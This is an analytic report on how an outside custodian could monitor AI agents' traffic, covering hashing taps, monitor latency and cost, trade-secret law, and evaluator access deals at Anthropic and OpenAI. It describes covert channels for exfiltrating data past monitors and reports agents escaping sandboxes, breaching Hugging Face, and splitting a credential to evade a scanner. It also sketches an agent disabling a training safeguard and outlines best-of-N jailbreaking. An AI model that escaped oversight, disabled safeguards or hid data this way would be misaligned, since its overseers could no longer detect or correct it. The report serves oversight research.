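Anthropic's contractor platforms would have been easier to test. The fault affected only those platforms, so requests from ordinary customer accounts would not have exposed it. But there were so many contractors that a custodian could probably have had a few testers among them without anyone noticing. It would have needed to know, though, that the platforms were a separate route.

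### The Oxford design for recording all traffic

A record of everything that crosses a data centre's boundary would help the custodian, who could check it without having to guess the routes in advance. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device for this purpose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They intend it for verifying treaties between rival states, so they assume that neither side trusts the other's chips. They published the design in April 2026 with Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, and a revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

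The device sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world. In the main version, it comes just after the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic and before the traffic reaches the individual machines. It computes hashes of the content going in and out and sends them to the custodian over a separate fibre. The custodian receives only these hashes, and it records when they arrived. The operator keeps the original data, along with the session keys if its internal links are encrypted.

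Later, the custodian can pick any hash and challenge the operator to produce the data behind it. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hash and reruns the model to check that the declared work really produced that output. The custodian learns whether the check succeeded but doesn't see the data. (A later section covers how such a facility could keep the data from both sides.)

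Choosing the samples after the event has a large advantage over sending test requests, because the operator has already committed to the hashes and can't treat the samples differently from the rest. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of revealing that 0.1% of records were misreported. The samples can come from internal as well as customer traffic, as long as it crossed the device.

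#### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The operator worries that the custodian's hashing chip might secretly send out more than hashes. The design therefore puts an optical splitter on the fibre to the custodian, which gives the operator a copy of everything sent. The operator computes the same hashes from its own data and compares them with that copy. Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together. It has no transistors or software, so both sides can inspect it much more easily than a chip.

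A chip could also hide a message in the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the operator's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on at regular times. The custodian has a splitter after that stage, so the custodian can check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

The custodian worries that the operator might hide data in the labels that computers attach to network packets. Some of these labels contain arbitrary numbers, which the device replaces with random ones. Neither side should be able to choose or predict the replacements, so each side commits to a number by sending the other its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. Both sides can watch the output through splitters to check that the device used the right values.

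Hashes protect the operator's secrets only if the data is hard to guess. If a hash covered a single token, the custodian could compute the hashes of all of the roughly 200,000 tokens a model uses and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a specialised chip could recover meaningful passages shorter than about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or computing each hash over many packets.

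#### What it would cost and what it would miss

Storage seems affordable. For 100,000 chips running at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of hashes would take up 200 petabytes and the operator's original data 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives for the original data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging.

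Several channels would stay open, and the largest is the model's own output. Rerunning a model doesn't always give the same text, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. For 200,000 chips at full capacity, the worst-case estimate is 40 megabits a second, enough to carry a one-terabyte model out of the data centre in under three days. More reproducible models would narrow this channel. Faked hardware failures could carry only about one kilobit a day. The device also doesn't limit information hidden in users' prompts, and it can't detect signals sent by radio or through power lines. The design relies on physical monitoring of the building to rule out other connections.

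The researchers have simulated the device in software, at about 39 megabits a second, but have not built the hardware. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, and point out that the components are already on the market. That makes the plan plausible, but the assembled device still needs testing by people trying to defeat it.

A custodian that wanted to monitor AI agents would also need the mirrored traffic, which the device doesn't provide, because a monitor can't recover the traffic's content from hashes. The custodian could check that the mirror was complete by hashing its own copy and comparing the results with the device's hashes. For this to work, the mirror would have to preserve the data exactly as it crossed the network, including the packaging.

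Most of the precautions against hidden signals are probably unnecessary when a company broadly wants to comply and the main risk is an accident like Anthropic's. A simpler tap that only counted and hashed traffic would catch many such accidents. But the tap's position would still matter, because if the 10,000 coding agents and the model they use run in the same data centre, their prompts and reasoning may never cross the centre's outer boundary. Cankaya and colleagues note that operators could place taps closer to the machines, and are themselves working on taps for the network between the chips.

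### Traffic that never reaches the copying point

Checking that the copy is complete cannot reveal an AI system whose traffic bypasses the gateway. A research team might use a separate cluster, or an employee might run a small model on a workstation. Neither system's traffic would appear in the mirror, and the sequence numbers would still have no gaps. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model because somebody first has to know about all of them.

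Baker and colleagues separate the problem into accounting for everything known data centres do and making sure there are no hidden ones. Cankaya's device addresses only known data centres. To find hidden ones, Scher and Thiergart favour tracking AI chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make the chips. A custodian could do something similar for a single company by comparing the chips the company has bought or rented with the clusters on the agreed list. This would miss the workstation, but it would make it hard for the company to leave a large cluster off the list.

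People inside the company can also help. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but they can't say how effective these would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. An engineer who builds a cluster outside the gateway presumably knows about it and could tell the custodian. But employees can report only what they notice, and a forgotten software flag may go unnoticed for months.

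## Can a monitor hosted elsewhere act in time, and what does it cost to run?

A complete copy of the traffic is of little use if the monitor reacts to it too late. Before anyone stops an agent, a message has to travel to the monitor and back, the monitor has to process it, and often a person has to decide whether the alert is serious. Moving the monitor to a custodian increases the travel time but need not change the processing time. It may also slow the human decision, because the custodian's analyst has to reach someone at the operator who can stop the agent.

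### Distance and reading time

Suppose a coding agent in the running example takes 150 steps to repair a test, and an inline monitor checks each step before it runs. The monitor needs half a second to read a step. A round trip to a machine in the same data centre might take 1 millisecond, while one between New York and London takes roughly 70. The delay that the checks add is:

steps × (round trip + reading time)

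- In the same data centre: 150 × (0.001 + 0.5) ≈ 75 seconds
- Across the Atlantic: 150 × (0.07 + 0.5) ≈ 86 seconds

The monitor's reading takes 75 seconds in both cases, and sending data across the ocean adds only about 10 seconds. If each step otherwise takes 10 seconds, the task lasts 25 minutes without a monitor. The checks make it 5% longer with a nearby monitor and 5.7% longer with a distant one, a difference few programmers would notice.

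This assumes that one connection stays open throughout the task. Opening a new encrypted connection for every check typically takes two more round trips, which would add another 21 seconds across the Atlantic.

Half a second is probably enough only for a small model that answers at once. A stronger monitor that reasons before it answers might take 10 seconds a step, which would double the time the task takes. Distance would then matter even less, but few operators would accept such a slow check on every step. They could reserve it for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending files out of the company. If 5 of the 150 steps were hard to undo, the slow checks would add less than a minute.

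### Products that can't wait

Distance matters much more when the check is very quick or the user expects an answer almost immediately. People in conversation usually reply within a fraction of a second. If a voice assistant has 300 milliseconds to start speaking, a 70-millisecond trip uses almost a quarter of that, and a half-second reading would take too long.

A streaming chatbot shows its answer as the model writes it, so a monitor has to check the text in small batches. Suppose an answer has 50 batches and a fast classifier reads each in 5 milliseconds. If the model pauses for each verdict, the checks add 0.3 seconds with a nearby monitor and 3.75 seconds with one across the Atlantic. The operator can avoid most of this delay by letting the model write the next batch while the monitor reads the last one. With the transatlantic monitor, the user then sees the whole answer about 75 milliseconds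 late.

Some automated trading firms compete over thousandths of a second or less, so even a language model hosted nearby would be too slow to check their trades inline. That check has to be a simple program with fixed limits that runs beside the trading system. A custodian could write the limits and review the trades afterwards.

A custodian could also avoid the distance by putting its own machine in the operator's data centre. The operator would then control the power supply and the network connection, though the custodian would notice if either failed.

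### When the operator can't reach the monitor

An inline monitor has to be available whenever the agents are working. If the custodian's machines or the link to them fails, the operator's system can either let actions through unchecked or block them until the monitor is back online.

A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the system lets actions through during an outage, the agents work without inline oversight for that long. This might be tolerable if outages came at random, but anyone who can cause an outage can choose when the checks stop. If the system blocks actions instead, all 10,000 agents stop, and the developer loses about 88,000 agent-hours of work a year. An outage at a custodian that serves several developers would then stop all of their agents at once.

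One compromise during an outage would be to let agents keep reading files and running tests while the system holds back anything that deletes data or sends it elsewhere. Somebody would have to sort the actions into these groups beforehand, and the sorting would rarely be tested in practice. The developer could also keep a small backup monitor on site, with instructions written by the custodian, but the operator would then have physical control of the only monitor running during the outage.

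Outages are less of a problem for an offline monitor. In 8.8 hours, the agents produce only about 150 gigabytes of text, which the operator can store and send when the custodian is back. However, the custodian receives no hashes during the outage, so the operator could rewrite any records made since the last hash arrived.

### How quickly people respond

For offline review, 70 milliseconds of travel makes no difference. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on the longer delays in this kind of review, based on the monitoring it expanded after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI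 expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that precede the human response. Activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, screen the traffic cheaply. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent reconstructs what happened in the cases the reviewer flags. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person, as Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* explains.

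OpenAI sends all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer model without running the probes first. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. A long-running agent can do a lot in one turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

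If each of these steps took the full 30 minutes, an hour and a half could pass between an action and a pause. An agent in the running example would write about 625,000 tokens in that time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it was supposed to work in.

The target for alerts also leaves out the time before the monitor detects anything. GovAI recommended that companies report the lag between an attack and its detection, which an outsider would need to compare monitors.

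In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI figures in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. In the replay, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

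The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI ran it on an incident it already understood and, as Diario TI points out, nobody has published an independent validation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) doesn't provide one, because its outside test covers the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, not the changes then in progress.

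Still, if the replay is roughly right, a custodian's monitor could have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, even if it received the traffic an hour late. But people might not have acted on the alarm. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were compromising an internal software service at OpenAI, but the run continued. OpenAI took the service offline only after it failed on 4 July, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Outside hosting would have shortened that week's delay only if the custodian could insist on a response.

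### Storage is cheap and reading is expensive

The agents in the running example would produce 0.4 terabytes of text a day, or 12 terabytes in 30 days. The Oxford researchers' estimate for storing a data centre's traffic implies about €18 of hard drive per terabyte, so the drives for a month of text would cost a little over €200. Backups and security would multiply that several times, but the total would still not be large.

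Each request repeats the conversation so far, so a gateway that keeps every request in full for a task of 150 equal steps stores about 75 times as much data as it needs to. The custodian would want to store only what is new in each request.

Having a model read the text costs far more. If a capable model costs $1 per million tokens, reading a day's 100 billion tokens once would cost $100,000, or $3 million over the same 30 days. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would find it impractical to retain and process every step its agents take. For plain text, processing is a much bigger obstacle than retention.

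Developers can reduce this cost, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifiers. The first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the newer system.

Most of the saving came from checking some exchanges more closely than others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5%. The probe adds very little computation because it reuses numbers, called activations, that the guarded model has already computed to write its answer. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations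 per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A custodian that receives only text can't run such a probe. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a version in which a small language model did the first screening, and it needed about eight times as much computing power as the version with the probe. If 23.7% is still the right baseline, a custodian using the text-only version would have a computing overhead of roughly 7%, compared with 1% for the operator. It would also lose some accuracy, since the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes and worked best together.

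Sending the activations to the custodian is hardly practical. For the same mid-sized model, they would take about 377 kilobytes per token at two bytes per value, so the daily copy would grow from 0.4 terabytes to about 38 petabytes.

Agents are also more expensive to monitor than chats. OpenAI estimates that its expanded system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, warns that the cost of monitoring agents can be comparable to the cost of running them. Anthropic's 1% figure is for classifiers that look for a narrow range of dangerous answers, while OpenAI's monitors look for deception, theft and sabotage across long tasks, and sometimes send an agent to investigate.

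### Who pays

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register the company does not intend to pass the 20% on to its customers. A custodian that repeated all of this monitoring would roughly double its cost. The custodian might also pay more than OpenAI for the same work, because it would have to buy access to a model at the market price unless the operator provided it free, which would give the operator back some control.

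The custodian could save money by reading only a sample. OpenAI already sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes have cleared, in case the probes missed something. At $1 per million tokens, reading 5% of the running example's traffic would cost $5,000 a day. A single bad transcript would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample, but if 100 transcripts showed the same behaviour, the chance of including at least one would be over 99%. A 5% sample of the message-board transcripts from the Hugging Face incident would have contained about 60 of them.

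Leaving traffic unread can also be expensive later. OpenAI is now searching its past records for other cases in which its agents gained unauthorised access, and The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that this costs more than $500,000 a day.

### Blocking inside, reviewing outside

These delays and costs are reasons to split the work. The operator runs fast checks beside the model, where activations are available and a network failure is less likely to stop the agents. The custodian reads a copy more slowly and looks for patterns across many steps and agents, which requires stored records.

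Fast checks miss such patterns. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a scanner blocked an agent's attempt to use a login credential. The agent then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later, so the scanner never received it whole. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are also likely to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination visible only at the group level.

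This arrangement gives the operator back control of the only monitor that can stop an action before it happens. The operator chooses what that monitor blocks, how sensitive it is and which traffic it covers. It may also have good reasons to loosen the monitor. For example, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause long-running agents, made the first version deliberately cautious, and then tuned it to interrupt people less. The custodian would learn of a bad change only from its effects, after the actions had gone through.

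The operator could reduce this problem by sending the probe's scores and a list of blocked actions along with the mirrored traffic. If the probe normally passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the share fell to 1% overnight, the custodian would have a reason to ask what had changed. Missing scores for a whole platform would be even more suspicious. But the operator computes the scores, and the custodian can't recompute them without the activations. The custodian could only compare them with its own classifier's results, and some disagreement would be normal because the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes.

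## Which trade secrets does the copy expose, and how have developers and evaluators settled access to them?

A custodian that looks for patterns across many agents needs a copy of everything they read and write. For a developer's internal agents, that copy would include much of what the company most wants to keep from rivals.

### What the traffic of internal agents reveals

An agent has to read source code before changing it, so its transcript contains long extracts from the files it opened. One transcript covers only a small part of the codebase, but the 10,000 agents in the running example would probably open most of the files in active use within weeks. The custodian would then have a fairly complete copy of the codebase, even though nobody had decided to send it.

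Agents that help with research also write about training methods and the architecture of new models (the number, size and arrangement of their layers). *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a company's training run costs $1 billion, a rival with methods eight months older would have to spend about $2 billion to match it. Those eight months of secrets would be worth up to $1 billion to the rival, though it would probably have found some of them itself.

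Transcripts also show what unreleased models can do and where they fail. This information could help a rival plan its own launches and would interest investors. Reuters reports that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings, so an analyst who reads about a failed training run may have information that could move a share price.

The agents' raw reasoning is valuable because a rival could train its own model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning examples from its larger model, R1. If a typical transcript in the running example were 1 million tokens long, the custodian would receive that many transcripts in eight days. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it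 gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users.

Some agents work on the company's own safeguards, and their transcripts may contain its monitors' instructions and alert thresholds. Anyone who obtained this information could look for harmful behaviour that the monitors would not flag.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are probably the company's most valuable secret. They wouldn't normally appear in the text, though an agent that opened a file of weights could copy part of it into a transcript. The operator could exclude such files without making the monitor much less useful.

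### When the evidence is also the secret

Suppose an agent overseeing a training run writes that a new data mixture is making the run unstable, that an automatic check will halt the run at the next spike, and that it will turn the check off until morning. A monitor should flag this because the agent is about to disable a safeguard. But the same passage reveals that the company has a new data mixture and what is wrong with it. If the operator deleted the research details, the custodian would know only that an agent had turned off a check, and couldn't tell whether this was a sensible part of the experiment.

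Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict with two sets. P is the information that the developer wants to keep private, and R is the information that the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem whenever the sets overlap:

P ∩ R ≠ ∅

Both lists include architecture, training details, datasets and the model's internal activity. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

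Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer that knows how an evaluator will measure its model has an incentive to build the model to do well on that measure. Similarly, an operator that knew the instructions and threshold of a custodian's monitor could, perhaps without meaning to, train agents whose misbehaviour stayed just below the threshold.

Keeping secrets out of published reports is the easier part of the problem, because an evaluator can read a secret without publishing it. Sato, who answered readers' questions about METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, listed "some longer reasoning trace extracts" among the redactions and said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of Anthropic's risk report with five passages missing from the public version. A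 custodian could also read everything and publish little, but the operator would have to agree to give it full access.

### What trade-secret law requires

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, define a trade secret in much the same way. The information must not be generally known, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a careless company can lose its protection.

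A developer can share its transcripts and still have a trade secret if the custodian first accepts a duty of confidentiality, restricts who can read the data and promises to use it only for monitoring. Emailing the transcripts to an auditor without any agreement would put the developer's secrets at risk. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some precautions of this kind. Researchers using METR's evaluation platform can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to access, and most of METR's services accept logins only from approved devices.

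If the custodian is a regulator, the developer must also consider what the government might do with the data. The US Supreme Court addressed this issue in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The company objected to a law that let the agency use the data in considering rivals' applications and disclose some of it to the public.

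The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the US Constitution, so the government may have to pay compensation for destroying them. Whether it owed Monsanto anything depended on the law in force when the company submitted each batch of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and Monsanto was entitled to rely on that guarantee. From 1978, the law stated how the agency could use and disclose new data, so a company that submitted data after that had no claim to compensation.

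A developer dealing with a regulator should therefore get an explicit guarantee of confidentiality before it sends any traffic. Even that guarantee may protect less than it appears to, because the Court did not block the disclosure and left Monsanto to seek compensation afterwards. Compensation would be a poor substitute for keeping a codebase secret. The constitutional rule also applies only to governments, so with a private custodian the developer must rely on its contract and ordinary trade-secret law.

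The EU Directive leaves in place any law that requires companies to give information to public authorities, along with the authorities' duties of confidentiality. It also protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing, if they act to protect the general public interest. The US Act's protection is narrower, covering confidential disclosures to government officials or lawyers made to report a suspected violation of the law. An American employee probably needs the company's permission to give secrets to a private custodian.

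The operator's permission may not be enough if the secrets belong to someone else. An agent may read code the operator has licensed from a supplier, or a chip design from a partner. The operator's contracts with those firms may forbid sharing the material with a custodian, however careful the custodian is.

### The negotiations of October 2026

The law lets developers share secrets safely but doesn't specify how much they should share. Their negotiations with evaluators in the autumn of 2026 are the best evidence of what they will accept.

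In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

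Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could choose what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters relied partly on unnamed sources, but it also saw an existing contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

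Reuters reported that Anthropic had settled its terms with METR by 15 October and planned three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds access similar to an employee's.

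The next table compares METR's terms with two arrangements at OpenAI. The Straits Times described the terms of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November terms for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
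|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | One from each organisation | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | An escort on site, and OpenAI devices that never left the premises | OpenAI may withhold material and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
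| Publication | METR decides, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Only a broad summary, while OpenAI received a 61-page report | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
| Can the evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, and dispute them | Not independently | They can explain how redactions affect their conclusions |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI kept back

Apart from the excluded material, Anthropic's staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Any redaction has to fall into a narrow category that the two sides defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This lets METR warn readers, who can't check the missing text themselves, if Anthropic is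 hiding something important.

The exclusion of model architecture would be hard to apply to a mirror of research agents' transcripts, because the agents write about architecture all the time. The operator would have to filter the transcripts before copying them, which would let it choose what the monitor reads again. Anthropic is also unlikely to send material about architecture to a custodian's servers every day if it won't show it to six vetted people in its own offices.

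The summer pilot at OpenAI had stricter rules on publication. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions, although OpenAI later told Reuters that evaluators could normally say whether it had made major ones. The two groups said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

The agreements OpenAI announced in November improve on the pilot in some ways. As Mowshowitz reports, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The attestation rule could keep an employee's mistaken remark from being published as a finding, but it also lets OpenAI keep a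 true remark out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence.

Of the other three assessors, METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It can draw samples from saved versions of the model and read the monitoring records for that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

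Critics argued that these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information to protect intellectual property, and that Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come from the companies' own announcements.

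Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

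### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who work with evaluators may have to decide for themselves which details they can share, and a dispute at OpenAI shows the risk. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. According to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the alleged violations included work that involved an outside evaluator. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were all safety or alignment researchers. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

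Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

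OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

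The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports identify neither the information nor the organisation that received it. The public evidence therefore doesn't show which account is right. The researchers may also have broken a rule that was unclear.

Even so, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. He is a party to the dispute and was relaying what others told him. But employees who don't know which details they may share have an obvious reason to say little.

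With a mirror, the operator and the custodian would agree in advance on what the copy contains, so less would depend on one employee's judgement. The custodian's analysts would still need insiders to explain some alerts, so the agreement should specify who may answer their questions and what those people may discuss. OpenAI's list of approved staff may help, since the people on it at least know they are allowed to talk, but it also lets OpenAI leave out the people most likely to criticise the company.

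### Do visitors or a mirror expose more?

These arrangements bring people to the data, whereas a mirror sends the data to an outsider and exposes far more text. An evaluator reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 160,000 tokens a day. Six evaluators reading full time for a year would get through roughly 220 million tokens, or 0.2% of what the agents in the running example produce in a single day. Evaluators can use AI models to search much more than this, but if those models run on the operator's computers, the text stays there.

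The value of the secrets depends little on the amount of text, though. An evaluator can read the most important documents first and ask an engineer why a method works. The answer may fit in one sentence, which the evaluator will remember after handing back the laptop. Presumably this is why the companies worry about evaluators who also work for rivals. OpenAI included "cool off periods" in its November protocols, a term that usually means a wait before someone can work for a competitor.

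Visitors can also see some things that a mirror would leave out. For example, METR had access to saved versions of an OpenAI model, while a custodian with a copy of the agents' text could read what a model had written but not run the model.

A mirror mainly adds the risk of losing material in bulk. A rival could distil a model from a stolen archive of transcripts, but not from what an evaluator remembers. The operator also has less control over a mirror than over a visit. On its own premises, it can record which files a visitor opens and end the visitor's access within minutes. If it stops trusting a custodian, it can cut off new traffic but has to rely on the custodian to delete what it already holds.

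A mirror better protects the custodian's own secrets, because the custodian can keep its monitor's instructions on its own machines. If evaluators work on the operator's devices instead, the operator may be able to see what they search for and how their monitor decides what to flag. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing methods for outside evaluation rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

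### Is access on the premises enough?

If evaluators can see whatever an employee sees, the developer may not need to send any traffic outside the company. Visits are probably better than outside custody for testing how well a monitor is built. During the pilot, METR and Redwood found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system that a custodian reading only transcripts might have missed, because it would not have had the system's code.

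Short visits work less well for checking that the monitor keeps running. Suppose evaluators visit for three weeks once a year, and a fault switches the monitor off for two weeks at a random time. They would be there while the monitor was off only if the fault began during the visit or in the two weeks before it. That is five weeks out of 52, or about a 10% chance. They might still find the fault in the logs later, unless it had also stopped the logging, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

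A team that stays all year, as METR's might at Anthropic, avoids the timing problem. But six people can't follow 10,000 agents, so they would need their own monitor on the company's premises. This arrangement, described earlier as reading in place, would protect most of the secrets that a mirror exposes while still letting the outsider read the traffic every day.

The operator would keep more control than with a mirror and could end the evaluators' access, so the agreement would need to guarantee computing power and notice, as it would for any monitor that runs on the operator's machines. The agreement could also let the evaluators send alerts outside without asking permission. They might report only that an agent had disabled a safeguard on a training run and that nobody had responded within a day, which a regulator could act on without learning anything about the data mixture.

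The terms published so far deal mainly with reports and don't appear to give evaluators a standing right to send such alerts. A team with METR's access could probably do most of what a custodian would do with a mirror of internal traffic if it also had that right and its own monitor. OpenAI's November terms leave Apollo further from that role, since OpenAI decides which staff Apollo can speak to and what Apollo can see.

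## What happens to users' privacy when their traffic is kept for monitoring?

A developer may show a custodian its own secrets, but much of the traffic from its products consists of other people's conversations. Anthropic withheld customer data even from METR. Many businesses also have zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, so there may be no log of their conversations. But a monitor needs a log to look for patterns over days or weeks, and in 2026 Anthropic and its business customers clashed over who should hold it.

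### Why a monitor needs stored conversations

A single request often shows no sign of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A monitor that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect the attempts. If the requests are stored, even a simple program could find 500 near-copies sent from one account in an afternoon.

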